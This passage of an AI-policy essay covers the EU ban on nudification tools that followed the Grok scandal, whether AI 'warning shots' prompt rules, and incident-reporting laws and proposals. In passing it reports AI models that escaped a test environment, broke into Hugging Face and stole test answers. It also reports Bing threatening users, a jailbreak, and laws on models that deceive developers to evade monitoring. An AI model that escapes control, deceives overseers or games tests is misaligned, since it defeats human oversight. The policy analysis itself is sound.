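One complication is that anyone can copy and alter an openly published model, and its developer cannot recall it. Another is that not much has improved for rules about defence since 2010, because many of the organisations that need to fix the flaws AI finds, or replace weakened cryptography, are the same utilities and hospitals that have always been slow to update.

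### Regulators and drafts

When Stuxnet became public, the Senate already had a detailed bill, and a committee approved it a week later. After the July intrusion, the best-known American proposals were much less developed. Representative Casar had posted a list of demands, and Amodei's plan came out in November as an outline.

No US federal agency has general authority over the safety of frontier models, so on Kingdon's account a federal rule is less likely than it was after Stuxnet. By the same reasoning, rules are more likely in Europe, California and New York, because legislatures there have already passed AI laws that they can amend.

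### Governments that want the capability

After Stuxnet, the United States could build cyberweapons and still require its waterworks to be secure, because the rules and the weapons applied to different systems. But a rule that delays a frontier AI model also delays the version that the military, the intelligence agencies and much of the economy want to use, so officials who worry about losing to China can object to almost any such rule.

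This makes strict safety rules less likely than they were after Stuxnet, but it may make other kinds of control more likely, since a government that values a technology has reasons to decide who gets it. The June order gives the NSA a role in deciding which models count as dangerous, and the export controls on Anthropic restricted access without setting any general safety standard.

Together, these differences make AI developers easier to regulate than infrastructure owners, but governments also have more reasons not to regulate them. Those reasons probably matter more at present, because the practical advantages of regulating a small industry help little until a legislature acts.

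### The Grok scandal

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress or sexualise people in real photographs. The New York Times (2026) estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images Grok posted in nine days probably contained sexualised imagery of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. The Center based its estimate on a random sample of 20,000 images out of 4.6 million, according to The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026).

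The estimate for children is only 0.5 percent of all the images, so it presumably rests on about 100 images in the sample. Sampling error alone could make it about a fifth too high or too low, but even the lowest plausible figure would have been shocking.

Britain could act at once because its regulator, Ofcom, already had powers over online platforms. Ofcom (2026) contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. Ofcom could fine X up to £18 million or 10 percent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever was greater. By 15 January, X said it had stopped the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. But in June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit AI-generated images were still on Grok's own platform.

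### From scandal to ban

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act already listed prohibited practices, but the 2024 version did not include "nudifier" apps. These apps had been spreading for years and had caused repeated scandals (Köver, 2026, *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*). Members of the European Parliament initiated the push for a ban, and Grok drew by far the most attention to the issue.

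Lawmakers also had a bill to which they could add the ban, the Digital Omnibus. The European Commission had proposed it in November 2025 to simplify the AI Act and postpone some of its duties. Governments were still negotiating the bill when the scandal broke, and Ireland's comments in a Council of the EU document (2026) supported using it to add the ban. Lawmakers also had a deadline, because without the bill the duties for high-risk AI systems would have started in August 2026.

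The Parliament backed a version with the ban in March, by 569 votes to 45 (European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*). Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, which Khaleej Times linked to the outrage over Grok (*European Union strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes*, 2026). The final vote followed on 16 June (Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*). The law took effect on 27 July (Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*), and companies had until 2 December to comply with the ban (European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026).

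The law's explanation of the ban does not name Grok, just as no rule passed after 2010 names Stuxnet, but Grok's connection to the ban is much better documented than Stuxnet's connection to those rules. *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that Belgium's digital minister backed what officials called the "Grok amendment". The timing also fits, since the ban came within months of the Grok scandal, after years of smaller scandals had led to no such ban.

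### What the ban covers

*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* sets out the reasoning behind the ban, which covers realistic intimate images, video and audio of identifiable people without their explicit consent, as well as child sexual abuse material. A company may not put a system on the EU market in either of these cases:

- The system is meant to produce such material.
- The system can foreseeably and repeatedly be made to produce it, and the company has not taken reasonable and adequate steps to prevent that.

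The second case can apply to general chatbots like Grok. Suitable safeguards include training a model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. They have to match the state of the art and demonstrably work, so a filter that is good enough today may not be in two years. A user breaks the ban only by deliberately making the material.

The campaign group AlgorithmWatch had warned that making developers of open models liable for every possible misuse would hurt research and leave the market to a few large companies. Under the new rules, Köver writes, anyone who removes the safeguards from an open model counts as the developer of a new system and is liable for it.

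The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). National authorities enforce the ban, and some are not ready. A week before the ban began to apply, 81 members of the European Parliament raised concerns that Belgium, Austria and Croatia had no proper framework for enforcing it. Germany's regulator, by contrast, has more than 40 new posts for AI Act work.

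Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, asks whether Europe needs more AI rules or should enforce the ones it has. She argues that the EU's existing law on online platforms should have helped prevent the Grok scandal. Her criticism of the response is fair, but the platform law would do little about a small nudifier site that is not part of a large platform.

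The ban clearly meets the test for a binding rule. As of early December 2026, it had been in force for only days, so nobody can yet say whether it will change practice or last.

### Why images and not hacking

The Grok images had identifiable victims, many of them women and children who had only appeared in a photograph. Anyone could understand the harm without an expert, and it was clear which company's product had caused it. After the Hugging Face intrusion, the victim praised the company responsible and asked for broader access to AI.

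The remedy was also relatively easy and familiar, because OpenAI and Google already blocked requests for images that digitally undress people, although users can sometimes get around the filters. No government wanted the capability for itself, so lawmakers could vote for the ban without worrying that China would gain an advantage.

One case can't show which of these advantages mattered most, but it does suggest a revision to Kingdon's account. What was waiting in January 2026 was less a finished proposal than a bill to which one could be added. The American security events had no equivalent bill. Congress has sometimes used the annual defence bill this way, but it failed to do so for incident reporting in 2021.

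The ban is weaker support for the idea that a small incident leads to rules against a larger danger, because it prohibits the harm that had already happened. In the same law, the Parliament was more lenient about AI in general. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems, and one of the two members who steered the law through the Parliament said "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act" (European Parliament's *AI Act*). The final vote, 423 to 57 with 174 abstentions, was on the whole package, so it does not show how many members supported the ban alone.

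### Whether a warning shot would work

People who expect a warning shot to bring action can now point to the image ban as well as to Colonial and Chernobyl. Their best argument is that a real failure can settle disputes that predictions cannot. If a model is caught copying itself out of its developer's control, or deliberately disabling the systems that monitor it, officials no longer have to imagine it. Engineers can also study the failure. Aircraft became safer partly because investigators studied crashes in detail.

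The July intrusion was close to the kind of event they had in mind, and it has not produced a binding rule. They can reasonably reply that five months is too soon to judge, since the grid's security rules took more than four years to arrive after the 2003 blackout. The EU's ban may have come quickly because its subject was unusually easy. But as more incidents accumulate, it will be harder to know whether the July intrusion caused any rule that follows.

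Others expect incidents to be explained away. On this view, an event serves as a warning shot only if people interpret it as one. If nobody was hurt, people can disagree about whether it was a narrow escape or proof that the safeguards were good enough. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, threatened some of its users. Microsoft limited the length of conversations, and many people treated the episode as a joke. Repeated incidents can be even easier to dismiss, because people find them less shocking over time.

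An incident may also lead people to want more AI, as the July intrusion did at Hugging Face. A pandemic made with AI's help would create demand for AI to find a vaccine. COVID-19 suggests that even enormous harm may not lead to lasting rules. It killed millions of people, yet governments have done much less to prepare for the next pandemic than many experts recommended.

This argument is convincing about ambiguous events, but nothing could count against it if every weak response is taken as proof that people explained the incident away. The image ban is evidence against the strongest version, because almost nobody in power dismissed those images as a minor bug. The sceptics are more useful when they argue that people who already understand a danger are more likely to recognise evidence of it, so advocates have to explain the danger before the incident.

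The events most likely to convince everyone are the ones that do the most damage, but a very advanced AI system might cause irreversible harm. A useful warning has to be bad enough to persuade people and come early enough for them to act on it, and such an event may never occur.

A third group worries more about a bad response than about inaction. Frightened officials use whatever powers they have, and may aim them at the wrong thing. The export controls on Fable are the best recent example, since according to Anthropic, older models had the same ability. Rules written in a hurry can also favour the companies rich enough to comply with them, as Sacks complains.

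The pipeline directives partly answer the concern about hasty rules. TSA had to rewrite the more detailed directive within a year, but it still had a working rule in 2026. However, an agency can correct a bad rule only if it keeps paying attention, and a ban on publishing open models could do damage that a later correction would not undo. The danger of haste is mainly a reason to draft rules before an incident. Kingdon's account also supports drafting early if the goal is for the incident to lead to action.

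### How companies respond now

When no one has a duty to investigate or report an incident, outsiders mostly learn from the press how a company responded. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) collected 9,705 entries from three public databases of AI incidents, using one news article to represent each entry. They used language models to classify the responses reported in 6,893 of these entries.

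An existing MIT list of ways to reduce AI risk did not cover the responses to actual incidents very well. Popchanovska and colleagues added nine types of response, including switching off a feature, investigating the cause, compensating victims, court cases, regulators' orders and denial. These made up between 37 and 42 percent of the responses in each database. For example, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy in 2023 after an order from the country's data protection authority, and Air Canada had to compensate a passenger over a refund policy that its chatbot had invented.

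Denial accounted for 288 of about 24,000 labels, or 1.2 percent. That probably understates how often companies avoid responsibility, because the category required an explicit public refusal or a report of avoidance, and incidents that companies keep quiet never enter a database.

The study also cannot show whether any response worked, as Popchanovska and colleagues make clear. A company's promise to improve its safeguards counts as a response even if the company never keeps it. This greatly limits what anyone can learn from the incidents, because an outsider can count announcements of new safeguards but cannot tell which safeguards prevented another failure.

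### What the law requires companies to report

Reporting duties could supply some of the missing evidence, but only for events that meet the legal definition of an incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions. The EU AI Act uses the term "serious incident", and California's SB 53 uses "critical safety incident".

| Law | What a company must report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
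|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of duties protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | The duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | Applies since August 2025 |
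| California's SB 53 | Four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same four kinds | 72 hours | Signed in December 2025, due to start in January 2027 |

The four kinds of incident in California's law are:

1. Someone steals, alters or gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this leads to death or injury.
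2. A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. The law sets the threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

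Only the fourth can apply before anyone is hurt. An earlier version of New York's act tied incidents to a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The final version adopted California's definition, which covers some dangerous behaviour that has not yet caused harm.

It is doubtful that any of these laws would have required a report on the Hugging Face intrusion. Nobody died, no infrastructure failed, and the data theft caused far less than a billion dollars in losses. California's fourth category comes closest, since the models escaped a controlled environment and the test probably wasn't designed to make them do so. But lawyers could dispute whether the models had deceived OpenAI, and whether stealing test answers showed a higher risk of catastrophe. A law meant to give early warning should make clear whether a company must report that its models broke into another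 company.

Other industries make more use of near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting them from AI companies. A broad reporting duty could bury important reports, because a developer could send thousands of trivial ones. Automatic monitoring won't catch everything. In one study that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than automatic monitors reported 38 percent of incidents in generative AI cloud services.

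California's law also defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so a very capable model that needed less computing power would not be covered. The state can fine large developers up to $1 million for a violation, which is a small sum for companies of this size. From 2027, the state's emergency office must publish a yearly summary of the reports without naming companies, which may help others learn from them.

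The state laws might not last. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and Congress could override them. Without them, American developers would have no general duty to report safety incidents unless a federal law imposed one.

### A proposal with three phases

Ortega, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes a more demanding system in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025). A developer would write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model to the public. This is a structured argument, with evidence, that the model doesn't pose an unacceptable risk. Any later event that weakens a claim in the argument would count as an incident.

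Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot help someone without security expertise attack critical infrastructure, then finds the model giving such a person step-by-step help with an attack on an electricity substation. The developer has to report this even if the attack fails, because the claim was wrong.

That is the preparatory phase. In the second phase, the developer must tell a government agency within 24 hours of discovering the incident, and the agency coordinates any emergency response. In the third, the agency can examine the model and the company's documents to find the cause. It can then order all relevant developers, including those that had no incident, to improve their safeguards.

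Ortega models this on existing American rules. Nuclear operators must report an event within 1 to 24 hours, depending on how serious it is, and must report some failures of backup equipment even if nobody needed the equipment at the time. Laboratories must report within 24 hours if a genetically engineered organism escapes containment. After a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in 1975, the regulator began a research programme on fire safety, which led to new rules in 1980.

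The proposal deals well with the worry that people will explain an incident away, because the developer says in advance what would prove it wrong, when it has less reason to make excuses. The proposal would also have given officials a more orderly way to handle the Fable jailbreak. An agency could have investigated whether Amazon's finding contradicted Anthropic's claims and, if so, required a fix, instead of restricting the model first.

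But that example also shows that what counts as an incident would depend on how developers word their claims. If Anthropic had claimed that Fable would not help anyone exploit software flaws, the jailbreak would have been an incident. If it had claimed only that Fable added nothing to what older models could do, it could have argued that there was nothing to report. Ortega recognises that this would give developers a reason to claim as little as possible, and suggests letting the agency review each case before release. That would bring the system close to the licensing that the June order ruled out.

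Giving one agency the power both to investigate incidents and to order changes could also be a mistake. In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and the Federal Aviation Administration writes the rules. An agency that did both might be reluctant to find that its own rules had caused an accident.

The proposal's largest gap is that Ortega wrote it for models that companies have released to the public, though Ortega notes that national security cases could in principle cover internal use. The models that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test. A version written after July 2026 would need to apply before release, from the time a company starts testing or using a powerful model internally.
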